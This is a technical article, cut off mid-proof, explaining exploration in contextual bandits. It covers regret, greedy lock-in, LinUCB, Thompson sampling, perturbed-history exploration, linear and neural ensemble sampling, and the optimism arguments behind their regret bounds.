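# Exploration with Randomly Perturbed Neural Ensembles in Contextual Bandits, and the Proofs of Optimism Behind It

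## Contextual bandits, regret and optimism

A contextual bandit is a model of repeated choice under uncertainty. In each round, an algorithm sees several options and some information about each, picks one, and observes only that option's reward. The name comes from "one-armed bandit", a term for a slot machine, so the options are called arms. The algorithm must use the same choices to earn rewards and to collect data. These aims can conflict, because another pull of the arm that looks best may add almost no information. One way to handle the conflict is to train an ensemble of models on past rewards with random noise added, then pick a model at random and use it to choose an arm. The theory of this method rests on ideas researchers first developed for simpler, linear algorithms.

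In round $t$, the algorithm receives a feature vector $x_{t,a}$ of $d$ numbers for each of $K$ arms. It chooses an arm $a_t$ and observes a reward $r_t$, which is the arm's mean reward plus noise. Li, Chu and colleagues (2010), in *A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation*, applied this setup to Yahoo's front page. The arms were the articles in the current pool, and the features described both the visitor and the article. The reward was 1 for a click and 0 otherwise, so an article's mean reward was its click probability. The algorithm could observe whether the visitor clicked on the article it showed, but not whether they would have clicked on a different one.

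Suppose that for one visitor three articles have click probabilities of 0.06, 0.05 and 0.02. Showing the third costs 0.04 clicks in expectation. Regret adds up these losses over $T$ rounds:

$$R(T)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big(\max_a \mu(x_{t,a})-\mu(x_{t,a_t})\Big),$$

where $\mu$ is the true mean reward. The sum uses means and not actual clicks, so luck with a particular visitor does not count. The best article can also differ from visitor to visitor, which makes this a tougher benchmark than the single most popular article. An algorithm that keeps losing a fixed amount per round has regret proportional to $T$ (linear regret) and has, in effect, failed to learn. If regret grows like $\sqrt{T}$, the average loss per round shrinks towards zero.

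### Why the best current estimate can lock in a bad arm

A greedy algorithm, which always picks the arm with the highest estimated mean, can have expected regret that grows linearly with the number of rounds $T$. Suppose two arms have 0/1 rewards with means 0.6 and 0.4, and the algorithm tries each once. With probability 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, the better arm returns 0 and the worse arm returns 1. The better arm's average is then 0 and the worse arm's average always stays above 0, so the algorithm never tries the better arm again. It then loses an average of 0.2 per round, so its expected regret is at least about 0.032 $T$.

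*Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes* (2026) cites proofs that such failures keep a substantial probability even when the greedy algorithm starts with many samples of each arm. Slivkins, Xu and Zuo (2025) give a general explanation in *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits*. They define a decoy as an alternative reward model that agrees with the true model about one inferior arm but makes that arm the best. If the greedy algorithm's estimates match the decoy, it chooses only that arm, and the resulting data cannot rule out the decoy. They prove that the algorithm gets stuck in this way with positive probability on almost all linear bandit problems with a fixed set of arms.

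Lock-in is not inevitable, though. Slivkins and colleagues also show that the greedy algorithm succeeds in linear contextual bandits if the contexts are diverse enough, because a changing stream of visitors produces varied data without deliberate exploration. *Be Greedy in Multi-Armed Bandits* (2021) reports that a large number of arms can have a similar effect. But a guarantee meant to cover every problem cannot rely on favourable contexts.

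*A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) gives an example with three arms. Arms 1 and 2 have had a thousand trials each, with 600 and 400 successes. Arm 3 has had five trials, with 2 successes. Arms 2 and 3 have similar estimates, but arm 2 is almost certainly worse than arm 1, while arm 3 may well be better. The greedy algorithm chooses arm 1 over both. A common fix, epsilon-greedy, picks an arm uniformly at random in a small fraction of rounds, so it explores arm 2 as often as arm 3. A better rule needs a measure of how uncertain each estimate is.

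### The linear model and the confidence radius

Most of the theory starts from the assumption that mean rewards are linear in the features: $\mu(x)=x^\top\theta^*$ for a fixed, unknown vector $\theta^*$. One parameter vector then serves all arms, and a click on one article carries information about similar ones. Write $x_s$ for the feature vector of the arm chosen in round $s$. The ridge estimate is the vector $\theta$ that minimises $\sum_{s\le t}(r_s-x_s^\top\theta)^2+\lambda\lVert\theta\rVert^2$, where $\lambda>0$ penalises large coefficients. It has a closed form:

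$$\hat\theta_t=V_t^{-1}\sum_{s=1}^{t}x_s r_s,\qquad V_t=\lambda I+\sum_{s=1}^{t}x_s x_s^\top.$$

The matrix $V_t$ is a tally of the directions in feature space that the algorithm has tried. An arm's uncertainty at the start of round $t$ is its norm under the inverse of this tally,

$$\lVert x\rVert_{V_{t-1}^{-1}}=\sqrt{x^\top V_{t-1}^{-1}x}.$$

With two features and $\lambda=1$, suppose the algorithm has played the arm (1, 0) 99 times and nothing else. Then $V$ is diagonal with entries 100 and 1. The arm (1, 0) has uncertainty 0.1, and the arm (0, 1) has uncertainty 1. An arm of length 1 halfway between them has uncertainty 0.71, because half of its squared length lies in the untested direction. Abeille and Lazaric (2017) make the general point in *Linear Thompson Sampling Revisited* that ridge regression predicts well on whichever arms an algorithm plays, but that this does not imply its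 estimate has reached $\theta^*$.

To turn uncertainty into an error bound, one multiplies it by a confidence radius. In the form that Lee and Oh (2024), in *Improved Regret of Linear Ensemble Sampling*, use, the radius is

$$\beta_t=\sigma\sqrt{d\log\Big(1+\frac{t}{d\lambda}\Big)+2\log\frac1\delta}+\sqrt{\lambda}\,S.$$

Here $\sigma$ bounds the size of the reward noise (its tails are no heavier than those of a Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma$), $S$ bounds the length of $\theta^*$, feature vectors have length at most 1, and $\delta$ is the failure probability one is willing to accept. The radius grows like $\sqrt{d\log T}$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the following holds in all rounds and for all feature vectors at once:

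$$|x^\top\hat\theta_t-x^\top\theta^*|\le\beta_t\,\lVert x\rVert_{V_t^{-1}}.$$

The error in an arm's estimate never exceeds the radius times the arm's uncertainty. Equivalently, $\theta^*$ always lies in an ellipsoid around the ridge estimate, narrow in well-tested directions and wide in the others.

The proof is harder than the one for ordinary regression because the data are not independent. An article with an unlucky start is shown less often, so earlier noise affects which data are collected later. Li and colleagues used the radius $1+\sqrt{\ln(2/\delta)/2}$, which assumes independence and does not grow with $d$. Abbasi-Yadkori, Pál and Szepesvári, in *Improved Algorithms for Linear Stochastic Bandits*, list that paper among several that made this mistake. They instead bound the size of the noise-weighted sum $\sum_s\eta_s x_s$ relative to $V_t$, where $\eta_s$ is the reward noise. This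 sum is a martingale, meaning that its expected next change is zero whatever has happened so far. For clicks (where $\sigma=1/2$), ten features, 10,000 rounds, $\lambda=S=1$ and $\delta=0.01$, the formula of Li and colleagues gives a radius of about 2.6, and the corrected formula gives about 5.4.

### Two ways to explore

An upper confidence bound algorithm adds a bonus to each estimate and picks the arm with the highest total:

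$$x_t=\arg\max_x\; x^\top\hat\theta_{t-1}+\beta_{t-1}\lVert x\rVert_{V_{t-1}^{-1}}.$$

The total is the highest value that any parameter vector in the ellipsoid assigns to the arm. Li and colleagues call their version LinUCB, and on a log of over 33 million Yahoo page events it got 12.5% more clicks than a standard bandit algorithm without features. (They treated the multiplier of the bonus as a quantity to tune, so the error in its derivation did not matter much there.)

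Thompson sampling, which dates from 1933, randomises the estimate instead. It draws a parameter vector from a distribution centred on the current estimate and picks the best arm under that draw. In the three-arm example of Russo and colleagues, it picks arms 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities of about 0.82, 0 and 0.18, so it explores arm 3, which might turn out best, but not arm 2, where exploration would be futile. With a uniform prior, two successes in five trials give arm 3's success probability a Beta(3, 4) posterior, under which it exceeds 0.6 with probability 0.18.

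For the linear model, Agrawal and Goyal (2012), in *Thompson Sampling for Contextual Bandits with Linear Payoffs*, draw from a Gaussian with mean $\hat\theta_{t-1}$ and covariance $v^2V_{t-1}^{-1}$, where $v=\sigma\sqrt{9d\ln(T/\delta)}$. This is considerably wider than the standard Bayesian posterior under Gaussian noise, which has $v=\sigma$. Abeille and Lazaric showed that the Bayesian justification is unnecessary, because any random shift of the ridge estimate works if it is large often enough and rarely too large. Their result allows other sources of randomness, including noise added to the rewards before fitting. Thompson sampling is also easier to compute when the set of arms is very large or infinite, since it only has to maximise a linear function over the arms, whereas maximising a linear function plus an exploration bonus is NP-hard in general.

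### What an optimistic choice achieves

Let $\tilde\theta_t$ be the parameter vector on which the algorithm acts in round $t$, and $x_t^*$ the arm that is truly best. The choice is optimistic if $x_t^\top\tilde\theta_t\ge x_t^{*\top}\theta^*$, that is, if the model values its chosen arm at least as highly as the best arm's true mean. In such a round

$$x_t^{*\top}\theta^*-x_t^\top\theta^*\;\le\;x_t^\top(\tilde\theta_t-\theta^*)\;\le\;2\beta_{t-1}\lVert x_t\rVert_{V_{t-1}^{-1}}.$$

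The left inequality is optimism. The right one holds for an upper confidence bound algorithm because $\tilde\theta_t$ and $\theta^*$ both lie within $\beta_{t-1}$ of the ridge estimate. So a large loss is possible only on an arm with large uncertainty, and playing that arm reduces its uncertainty from $w$ to $w/\sqrt{1+w^2}$.

This cannot go on for long. Each play multiplies the determinant of $V$ by $1+w_t^2$, where $w_t$ is the uncertainty of the arm played, and the determinant can only grow so much with features of length at most 1. Abbasi-Yadkori, Pál and Szepesvári (2011), in *Online Least Squares Estimation with Self-Normalized Processes*, give the resulting bound, which for $\lambda\ge1$ reads $\sum_t w_t^2\le 2d\log(1+T/(d\lambda))$. The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality then turns a bound on squares into a bound on the sum:

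$$R(T)\le 2\beta_T\sqrt{2dT\log\Big(1+\frac{T}{d\lambda}\Big)},$$

which is of order $d\sqrt{T}\log T$. It is worth putting numbers into this. With the click example above (ten features, radius 5.4) the bound after 10,000 rounds is about 12,750, which is useless, since nobody can lose more than one click per round. After a million rounds it is about 0.2 per round. Bounds of this type describe how regret grows, and practical performance is often far better.

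An upper confidence bound algorithm is optimistic in every round, as long as the ellipsoid contains $\theta^*$. Thompson sampling is optimistic only when the sampled parameter gives the chosen action an estimated reward at least as high as the true optimal reward. Abeille and Lazaric split its regret into the right-hand side of the inequality above, which the same argument controls, and a leftover part, $x_t^{*\top}\theta^*-x_t^\top\tilde\theta_t$, which is positive exactly when optimism fails. To control the leftover, they need optimism to have at least a constant probability in each round, and this requires anti-concentration, a lower bound on the chance of a large deviation. The random shift must therefore be about as large as $\beta_t$ in the one direction that matters. That direction isn't known in advance, so the shift has to be that large in all $d$ directions, which makes its total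 length about $\beta_t\sqrt d$. The resulting bound for linear Thompson sampling is of order $d^{3/2}\sqrt T$, up to logarithms, which is a factor $\sqrt d$ worse than the bound for the upper confidence bound algorithm.

### Frequentist and Bayesian regret

All of this concerns frequentist regret, where $\theta^*$ is fixed and the bound must hold for every $\theta^*$ the assumptions allow. Bayesian regret instead averages over $\theta^*$ drawn from a prior distribution. Russo and Van Roy (2013) proved in *Learning to Optimize Via Posterior Sampling* that the Bayesian regret of linear Thompson sampling is of order $d\sqrt T\log T$, without the extra factor of $\sqrt d$.

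The reason is that, if the prior is right, the true $\theta^*$ and the sampled $\tilde\theta_t$ have the same distribution after any sequence of observations. The value of the best arm then has the same expectation under both, so the leftover part of the regret, which is the difference between these two values, averages to zero. The proof therefore doesn't need to show that optimism is likely. This argument fails when $\theta^*$ is fixed, because $\theta^*$ and $\tilde\theta_t$ no longer have the same distribution.

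The Bayesian guarantee is weaker than a frequentist one because it only bounds regret averaged over the prior. If this average is $B$, then by Markov's inequality problems with regret above $100B$ have at most 1% of the prior probability, but the problem at hand may be one of them. Russo and Van Roy also show that when the prior is wrong, the bound grows by at most a factor of $c$ if the true distribution of problems has a density at most $c$ times that of the assumed prior. No such finite $c$ exists for a single fixed problem and a continuous prior, so a frequentist bound does not follow.

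The extra $\sqrt d$ seems to come from the widened distribution itself rather than from loose proofs. Jaiswal, Pati and colleagues (2026), in *Posterior Tempering Explains Variance Inflation in Linear and Generalized Linear Thompson Sampling*, describe the widening as raising the likelihood to a power $\alpha<1$. With $\alpha$ proportional to $1/d$, they obtain an upper bound on regret of order $d^{3/2}\sqrt T\log T$ and a lower bound of order $d^{3/2}\sqrt T$. No algorithm can beat order $d\sqrt T$ when the number of arms is unlimited. Without the widening, linear Thompson sampling can have linear regret on some problems, according to a result by Hamidi and Bayati that Lee and Oh cite. *Variance-sensitive Thompson sampling for generalised linear bandits, revisited* (2026) remarks that the frequentist theory is still developing for models with more structure than independent arms.

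### The history up to round t

Frequentist proofs for randomised algorithms proceed round by round, conditioning on the history at each step. Agrawal and Goyal define the history $\mathcal H_{t-1}$ as all arms played, rewards observed and feature vectors shown through round $t-1$. Other papers write $\mathcal F_{t-1}$ for the same idea. The conditional probability $P(A\mid\mathcal H_{t-1})$ is the chance of the event $A$ given that history. Given the history, the ridge estimate, the matrix $V_{t-1}$ and every arm's uncertainty are fixed. Once the current feature vectors are also known, an upper confidence bound algorithm's choice is deterministic. Thompson sampling's choice still depends on its next random draw, and the probability of optimism is taken over that draw alone.

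It matters that the lower bound on this probability holds for practically every history, not just on average. A method could be optimistic with probability one half overall because half of all histories make optimism certain and the other half make it impossible. In the bad half, it could then lose a fixed amount in every later round, and regret would be linear. The greedy algorithm fails this way. In the two-arm example, before any data come in, it has a good chance of settling on the better arm. But if the first reward is 0 from the better arm and 1 from the worse, it never chooses the better arm again.

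Lee and Oh's definition of the history includes the random numbers the algorithm has generated. This changes little for Thompson sampling, which draws a new sample each round. But if an algorithm draws noise once and keeps it, conditioning on the history also fixes that noise, and under some histories the probability of optimism may be extremely small.

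## How an ensemble trained on perturbed rewards explores

Thompson sampling draws a model's parameters from a distribution, which is easy for a linear model but hard for a neural network. An algorithm can avoid this problem by adding random noise to its recorded rewards, fitting the model to the noisy rewards, and using the fitted model to choose actions.

The three-arm example of Russo and colleagues shows why perturbing rewards leads to sensible exploration. Arms 1 and 2 have each been tried a thousand times, but arm 3 only five times. Suppose the algorithm adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.5 to every recorded reward and then averages the rewards for each arm. Over a thousand rewards the noise mostly cancels and typically moves the average by 0.016, while over five rewards it typically moves the average by about 0.22. Arm 3 then has the highest average with probability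 0.19 and arm 2 practically never does, almost exactly as under Thompson sampling.

### From noisy rewards to a noisy estimate

In the linear model, let $z_s$ be the Gaussian noise, with standard deviation $\sigma_R$, that the algorithm adds to the reward $r_s$. The ridge estimate is linear in the rewards, so the perturbed estimate splits into two parts:

$$\tilde\theta_t=V_t^{-1}\sum_{s=1}^{t}x_s(r_s+z_s)=\hat\theta_t+V_t^{-1}\sum_{s=1}^{t}x_sz_s.$$

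The first part is the ordinary ridge estimate, and the second is pure noise whose effect on an arm depends on which arms the algorithm has played.

For most arms this effect is about as large as $\sigma_R$ times the arm's uncertainty, but it is zero for an arm in a direction the algorithm has never played. In the earlier example with two features and $\lambda=1$, the algorithm had played the arm (1, 0) 99 times and the arm (0, 1) never. The noise in the estimate for (1, 0) has a standard deviation of about $0.1\,\sigma_R$, which is $\sigma_R$ times the arm's uncertainty of 0.1. The estimate for (0, 1) has no noise, although the arm's uncertainty is 1, because there are no rewards in that direction to perturb.

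Lee and Oh close this gap with an initial perturbation, a random vector $w$ that they add to the sum $\sum_s x_sz_s$. This amounts to shrinking the estimate towards a random point instead of towards zero. If $w$ has covariance $\lambda\sigma_R^2I$, then for any fixed sequence of arms the noise in an arm's estimate is

$$x^\top V_t^{-1}\Big(w+\sum_{s=1}^{t}x_sz_s\Big)\sim\mathcal N\big(0,\;\sigma_R^2\,\lVert x\rVert_{V_t^{-1}}^2\big).$$

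Its standard deviation is now exactly $\sigma_R$ times the arm's uncertainty, including for arms without data.

For their regret bound, Lee and Oh set $\sigma_R$ equal to the confidence radius $\beta_T$, so that an upward shift of one standard deviation makes up for the largest underestimate the confidence bound allows. In the click example of the previous section, this adds noise with a standard deviation of 5.4 to rewards of 0 or 1. Janz, Akhavan and Szepesvári (2026), in *Sharp analysis of linear ensemble sampling*, generate noise with standard deviation 1 and multiply the whole noise term by a constant times the current radius, so the spread follows the confidence ellipsoid from round to round.

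### Perturbed-history exploration

Perturbed-history exploration fits one model per round and draws all the noise anew each time. With Gaussian noise, round $t$ goes as follows:

1. Draw a new vector $w$ and a new noise value for each of the $t-1$ recorded rewards.
2. Fit the model to the perturbed rewards.
3. Pull the arm that this model rates highest and observe its reward.
4. Record the true reward and throw the noise away.

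Given the history, the fitted parameter has a Gaussian distribution with mean $\hat\theta_{t-1}$ and covariance $\sigma_R^2V_{t-1}^{-1}$. Linear Thompson sampling draws from the same distribution, so the two algorithms are the same in this case. Perturbing the history has the advantage of requiring only a routine for fitting the model, and such routines exist for many models whose posterior nobody can compute.

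*Perturbed-History Exploration in Stochastic Linear Bandits* (Kveton, Szepesvári and colleagues, 2019) introduced the linear version with coin flips in place of Gaussian noise. For every recorded reward, which must lie between 0 and 1, the algorithm generates $a$ pseudo-rewards, each 0 or 1 with equal probability, and fits the model to the real and pseudo-rewards together. Instead of using a vector $w$, it starts by pulling $d$ arms whose feature vectors span the whole space, so that every direction has some data to perturb.

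The pseudo-rewards are fair coin flips because no random quantity between 0 and 1 has a larger variance, so even one pseudo-reward per real reward gives the estimate at least as much artificial noise as real noise. If both kinds of noise were Gaussian, the pseudo-rewards would be at least as likely to raise an arm's estimate by a given amount as bad luck was to lower it by that amount. From this informal argument, Kveton and colleagues suggest that any $a>1$ is enough for sublinear regret. But their theorem sets $a$ to about 16 times the square of a confidence radius, which is more than 600 pseudo-rewards for each real one with ten features, 10,000 rounds and $\lambda=1$. The sum of $a$ coin flips then has a standard deviation of $\sqrt a/2$, or about twice the confidence radius, so the theorem again needs noise on the scale of $\beta_T$.

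Using coin flips as pseudo-rewards is also practical when the real rewards are clicks. Both are 0 or 1, so an ordinary logistic regression routine can fit them together without modification. Kveton and colleagues use this approach in a second algorithm, LogPHE.

### Ensemble sampling

Ensemble sampling keeps its noise. Lu and Van Roy (2017), in *Ensemble Sampling*, present it as an approximation to Thompson sampling for models such as neural networks. In the linear case with $m$ members, it works like this:

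1. Before the first round, draw a separate vector $w^j$ for each member $j$.
2. In each round, pick one member uniformly at random and pull the arm it rates highest.
3. Observe the reward $r_t$. For each member, draw one noise value $z_t^j$ and add the reward $r_t+z_t^j$ to that member's data.
4. Update all $m$ members.

Every member trains on every pull, including pulls that other members chose, so the members share the matrix $V_t$ and differ only in $w^j$ and the noise added to their rewards. Each update takes little computation, because the algorithm can keep a running sum $w^j+\sum_sx_s(r_s+z_s^j)$ for each member and multiply it by $V_t^{-1}$.

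Lu and Van Roy use noise with the same variance as the real reward noise and draw each member's starting point from the prior. They show that if the sequence of arms were fixed in advance, the members would be independent draws from the exact Bayesian posterior. But the members choose the arms, so their noise affects which data the algorithm collects. Given the arms played, a member's accumulated noise therefore no longer has the distribution it was drawn from.

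Stored noise can leave an ensemble stuck on the worse arm. In the previous section's example, the two arms have means 0.6 and 0.4. Suppose the better arm has returned 0 on its only pull, while the worse arm has settled at an average of 0.4 after very many pulls. Each model averages rewards with added noise of standard deviation 0.5, so its estimate for the better arm is higher only if the noise on that single pull exceeds 0.4, which has probability 0.21. Perturbed-history exploration redraws this noise every round and will try the better arm after about five rounds on average. An ensemble keeps the same noise until the algorithm pulls the arm again. With one member, the algorithm never pulls the better arm again with probability 0.79. This probability falls to 0.09 with ten members and to less than 0.001 with thirty.

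A very small ensemble behaves much like a greedy algorithm. In simulations with a neural network, Russo and colleagues found that smaller ensembles can do better over short horizons but are prone to settling on a suboptimal arm too early. For linear models, Janz and colleagues prove that an ensemble of at most $d/2$ members has linear regret on some problems.

### The cost of fresh noise, and the case of T members

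Perturbed-history exploration draws $t-1$ noise values in round $t$, which adds up to about $T^2/2$ over $T$ rounds. Ensemble sampling draws only $T$ per member. For 10,000 rounds, that is about 50 million draws for perturbed-history exploration and 100,000 for an ensemble of ten. Sun, Wang and Xu (2025), in *Provable Anytime Ensemble Sampling Algorithms in Nonlinear Contextual Bandits*, give this difference as a main reason to store the noise, and call the quadratic number of draws impractical for large $T$.

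An algorithm can avoid the quadratic count in linear models, though. The estimate depends on an arm's rewards only through their sum, so Kveton and colleagues draw the total of each arm's pseudo-rewards directly from a binomial distribution. The computation per round then depends on the number of arms and features but not on $t$. With Gaussian noise, an algorithm can do the same even if the feature vectors change every round, because the noise term is a single Gaussian vector with a known covariance. Lu and Van Roy say that a linear model doesn't warrant ensemble sampling, since exact Thompson sampling is efficient there.

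Lee and Oh show that the ensemble algorithm coincides with perturbed-history exploration when it has $T$ members and uses each exactly once, with member $t$ choosing the arm in round $t$. Member $t$'s noise has not influenced any earlier choice of arm, so drawing it in advance is equivalent to drawing it in round $t$, as perturbed-history exploration does. The fixed order matters because an algorithm that picked uniformly at random among $T$ members would use only about 63% of them in $T$ rounds, some of them several times.

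An ensemble therefore never needs more than $T$ members, and the number of members controls how often the algorithm reuses the same noise. With ten members and 10,000 rounds, it acts on each member about a thousand times.

*Linear Ensemble Sampling with Smaller Ensembles* (Hwang and Oh, 2026) describes an intermediate design that keeps an ensemble but redraws every member's noise once the matrix $V$ has grown by a set factor in some direction since the last redraw. If the factor is 2, the determinant of $V$ at least doubles between redraws, so with ten features, 10,000 rounds and $\lambda=1$, there can be at most 99 redraws. Each redraw also takes little computation, because the algorithm generates one Gaussian vector per member with covariance $V$ instead of new noise for each past reward.

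### The neural versions

Earlier neural bandit algorithms, NeuralUCB and NeuralTS, adapt the upper confidence bound and Thompson sampling to neural networks by using the network's gradient as the feature vector. The matrix $V$ then has a row and a column for every weight, which makes ten billion entries for a network with 100,000 weights. In practice, implementations keep only the diagonal, for which the guarantees no longer hold. Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Neural Contextual Bandits Through Perturbed Rewards*, avoid the matrix by perturbing the rewards. Their algorithm, NPR, uses a neural network for perturbed-history exploration, and Sun and colleagues' Neural-ES uses one for ensemble sampling.

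Both fit a fully connected network $f(x;\theta)$ by reducing the loss

$$\frac12\sum_{s=1}^{t}\big(f(x_s;\theta)-(r_s+z_s)\big)^2+\frac{\lambda N}{2}\,\lVert\theta-\theta_0\rVert^2,$$

where $N$ is the number of units in each hidden layer and $\theta_0$ holds the random weights with which training begins. The first term is the squared error on the perturbed rewards. The second keeps the weights close to $\theta_0$, whereas ridge regression keeps them close to zero. Zero would be a poor centre for a network of this kind, because at zero all its gradients vanish and gradient descent cannot move away. Staying near $\theta_0$ also matters for the theory, which approximates the network by a linear function of $\theta-\theta_0$.

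Both papers use an initialization $\theta_0$ that gives the network two identical halves. Their outputs cancel when the second half of each feature vector repeats the first, so the untrained network predicts exactly 0 for every arm.

NPR and Neural-ES both start by pulling each of the $K$ arms once. In every later round, NPR pulls the arm with the highest predicted reward, draws new noise for the entire reward history, and runs gradient descent on the loss. Neural-ES instead picks one of $m$ networks uniformly at random and pulls the arm for which that network predicts the highest reward. After observing the reward, it adds one noise value per network and updates all of them by gradient descent. Because the number of gradient steps is limited, the networks only approximately minimise the loss, and the error has to be accounted for in the proofs.

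All members of Neural-ES share the same $\theta_0$, so they differ only because of the noise on the rewards. Neural-ES has no counterpart of the vector $w$, and without the initial pulls its members could all give the same reward estimate for an arm with no data, as happened with the arm (0, 1) in the linear example.

One pull only partly fixes this. If the algorithm in that example plays (0, 1) once, the arm's uncertainty falls to 0.71, but the noise in its estimate has a standard deviation of only $0.5\,\sigma_R$. For that standard deviation to equal the confidence radius times the arm's uncertainty, $\sigma_R$ must be 1.41 times the radius. Both papers enlarge the noise by a factor like this, which depends on how well the initial pulls cover the arms.

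For networks, storing noise reduces the number of draws by less than the comparison of $T^2$ with $T$ suggests. Both papers assume the same $K$ arms in every round. Up to a constant, the squared error then depends on an arm's rewards only through their number and average, so NPR could draw one noise value per arm each round instead of one per past reward. With 50 arms, this would take 500,000 draws in 10,000 rounds. Storing noise makes a bigger difference when the feature vectors keep changing, as they do with a stream of news readers.

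Training takes far more computation than drawing noise. In their experiments, Sun and colleagues use 100 steps of gradient descent per update. If each step goes through the whole history, one network processes about five billion examples in 10,000 rounds, and an ensemble of ten processes about 50 billion. Sun and colleagues note that separate machines can train the members in parallel, though this uses more memory.

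Stored noise has a more useful advantage if the algorithm trains incrementally. A member's old targets never change, so last round's weights already fit them well and a little extra training may be enough. In their neural experiments, Lu and Van Roy took three gradient steps per member each round, on batches of 64 examples, so the computation per round does not grow with $t$. Fresh noise changes every target in every round, so a few steps from the previous weights may not be enough to fit the new ones.

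### Other ways to make the members differ

Lu and Van Roy's neural version gives each member its own random initial weights and penalises distance from them. The members' predictions for an arm therefore differ even before its first pull, so the separate initial weights replace the vector $w$. This makes the analysis harder because the members no longer share a single linear approximation around one $\theta_0$.

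Bootstrapping makes the members of an ensemble differ by training each one on a random resample of the data. On its own, it fails when data are scarce. If the better of two arms has returned 0 on its only pull, any resample that includes that pull still shows a reward of 0, so no member will learn from it to predict a higher reward. Bootstrapped ensembles therefore need another source of variation. *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) recommends adding a fixed, untrained random network to each member's trainable one. Training corrects the sum of the two networks where there are data, while the random networks keep the members' predictions different elsewhere.

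### Ensemble++: new combinations of stored noise

Li, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Exploration via Ensemble++*, separate the estimate from the noise. For a linear model, their algorithm keeps one ridge estimate and $m$ vectors $a_1,\dots,a_m$. Each vector is a stored noise term like the one in ensemble sampling, scaled down by $\sqrt m$. In every round the algorithm draws $m$ new random weights $\zeta_j$ and acts on

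$$\tilde\theta_t=\hat\theta_{t-1}+\sum_{j=1}^{m}\zeta_j\,a_j.$$

With Gaussian weights, the algorithm can produce infinitely many models from $m$ vectors. If it instead picks one weight at random, gives it a random sign, and sets the rest to zero, it comes close to ordinary ensemble sampling.

In the example of the ten stuck members, every member has noise below 0.4 on the better arm. A Gaussian combination of the same ten values can still exceed 0.4, because the weights can be negative or large, and it typically does so in about one round in six. Exploration depends on the overall size of the stored noise in each direction, whatever its sign. The method still needs enough vectors, because combinations of $m$ vectors can explore at most $m$ directions at a time.

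Li, Xu and colleagues prove that, with $m$ of order $d\log T$, the covariance of the combined noise stays between 0.5 and 1.5 times the covariance that exact Thompson sampling would use. The constants are large enough that, for ten features, 10,000 rounds, $\lambda=1$ and a failure probability of 0.01, their condition requires about 47,000 vectors, more than the number of rounds. In their simulation with 50 features, eight vectors nearly matched Thompson sampling.

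To train a network in this way, they use each reward twice for each vector, once with the noise added and once with it subtracted. In the linear case, writing $b$ for the estimate of the true parameter, the two squared errors add up to

$$\big(r+z_j-x^\top(b+a_j)\big)^2+\big(r-z_j-x^\top(b-a_j)\big)^2=2\,(r-x^\top b)^2+2\,(z_j-x^\top a_j)^2.$$

So $b$ learns from the rewards alone and $a_j$ from the noise alone. In the neural version, $b$ and every $a_j$ share one network that computes features from the input, which takes much less memory than $m$ separate networks. Each noise vector also includes a fixed random part as a prior. The algorithm trains on a buffer of limited size for a fixed number of steps per round, which keeps the computation per round constant.

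### A random member or the highest prediction

An algorithm could score each arm by the highest prediction any member makes for it and pull the arm with the highest score, instead of acting on one random member. This makes the ensemble an upper confidence bound method. With independent Gaussian noise, a random member's prediction for a given arm exceeds the ridge estimate by at least one standard deviation with probability 0.16, however large the ensemble. The highest prediction among ten members does so with probability 0.82, and the highest among thirty with probability 0.99.

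*Anti-Concentrated Confidence Bonuses for Scalable Exploration* (2021) applies this idea to linear bandits. It trains an ensemble on pure noise and uses the largest deviation among the members as an arm's bonus. One version draws new noise each round, and another saves computation by drawing it once. With a suitable ensemble size, the bonus is large enough to give a valid upper confidence bound and small enough to keep LinUCB's regret bound.

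Using the highest prediction takes more computation than acting on a random member, because all $m$ models must evaluate every arm instead of just one. The highest values for two arms may also come from different members, so together they don't correspond to a single consistent model. If some members are bad models, using the highest prediction favours their mistakes. *Towards Tractable Optimism in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) reports that, in ensembles that predict how an environment will respond to actions, choosing the most optimistic prediction tended to select the least accurate models. To address this, the paper excludes members whose predicted returns lie too far from the ensemble's average.

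## Proving optimism when the noise is redrawn every round

Because perturbed-history exploration redraws all its noise every round, each round's noise is independent of everything that happened before it. This makes a regret bound much easier to prove than with stored noise. The proof first shows, without assuming anything about the noise, that an algorithm has low regret if its estimates are accurate enough and it is optimistic often enough. It then shows that noise of the right size makes optimism likely.

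### A regret bound for algorithms that are often optimistic

Lee and Oh prove this result for any linear bandit algorithm that forms a parameter vector $\tilde\theta_t$ in each round and plays the arm this vector rates highest. The vector may come from perturbed rewards, from Thompson sampling or from anywhere else, as long as it meets two conditions:

1. Concentration: for every feature vector $x$, the estimate $x^\top\tilde\theta_t$ is within $\gamma\lVert x\rVert_{V_{t-1}^{-1}}$ of the truth, so no arm's error exceeds $\gamma$ times its uncertainty.
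2. Optimism: given the history and the current feature vectors, there is a probability of at least $p$ that the round is optimistic and condition 1 holds.

Then, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$R(T)\le\gamma\Big(1+\frac2p\Big)\sqrt{2dT\log\Big(1+\frac{T}{d\lambda}\Big)}+\frac{\gamma}{p}\sqrt{\frac{2T}{\lambda}\log\frac1\delta}.$$

The first term dominates and is of order $(\gamma/p)\sqrt{dT\log T}$. If the conditions hold only with high probability, their failure probability is added to that of the bound. The theorem also allows condition 2 to fail on a few histories. With fresh noise, these are only the histories in which the confidence ellipsoid does not contain $\theta^*$.

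An upper confidence bound algorithm meets the conditions with $\gamma=2\beta_T$ and $p=1$. The leading term is then three times the bound from the direct argument, a modest increase for a theorem that covers both kinds of algorithm. The greedy algorithm's estimates are accurate enough to meet condition 1 with $\gamma=\beta_T$, but it fails condition 2 because its probability of optimism is zero after an unlucky start.

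### From a probability to a regret bound

The proof first splits the loss in round $t$ into two parts, as in the analysis of Thompson sampling:

$$x_t^{*\top}\theta^*-x_t^\top\theta^*=\big(x_t^{*\top}\theta^*-x_t^\top\tilde\theta_t\big)+\big(x_t^\top\tilde\theta_t-x_t^\top\theta^*\big).$$

The first part is positive when optimism fails. The second part is the estimation error for the arm the algorithm plays. By condition 1, this error is at most $\gamma w_t$, where $w_t$ is that arm's uncertainty.

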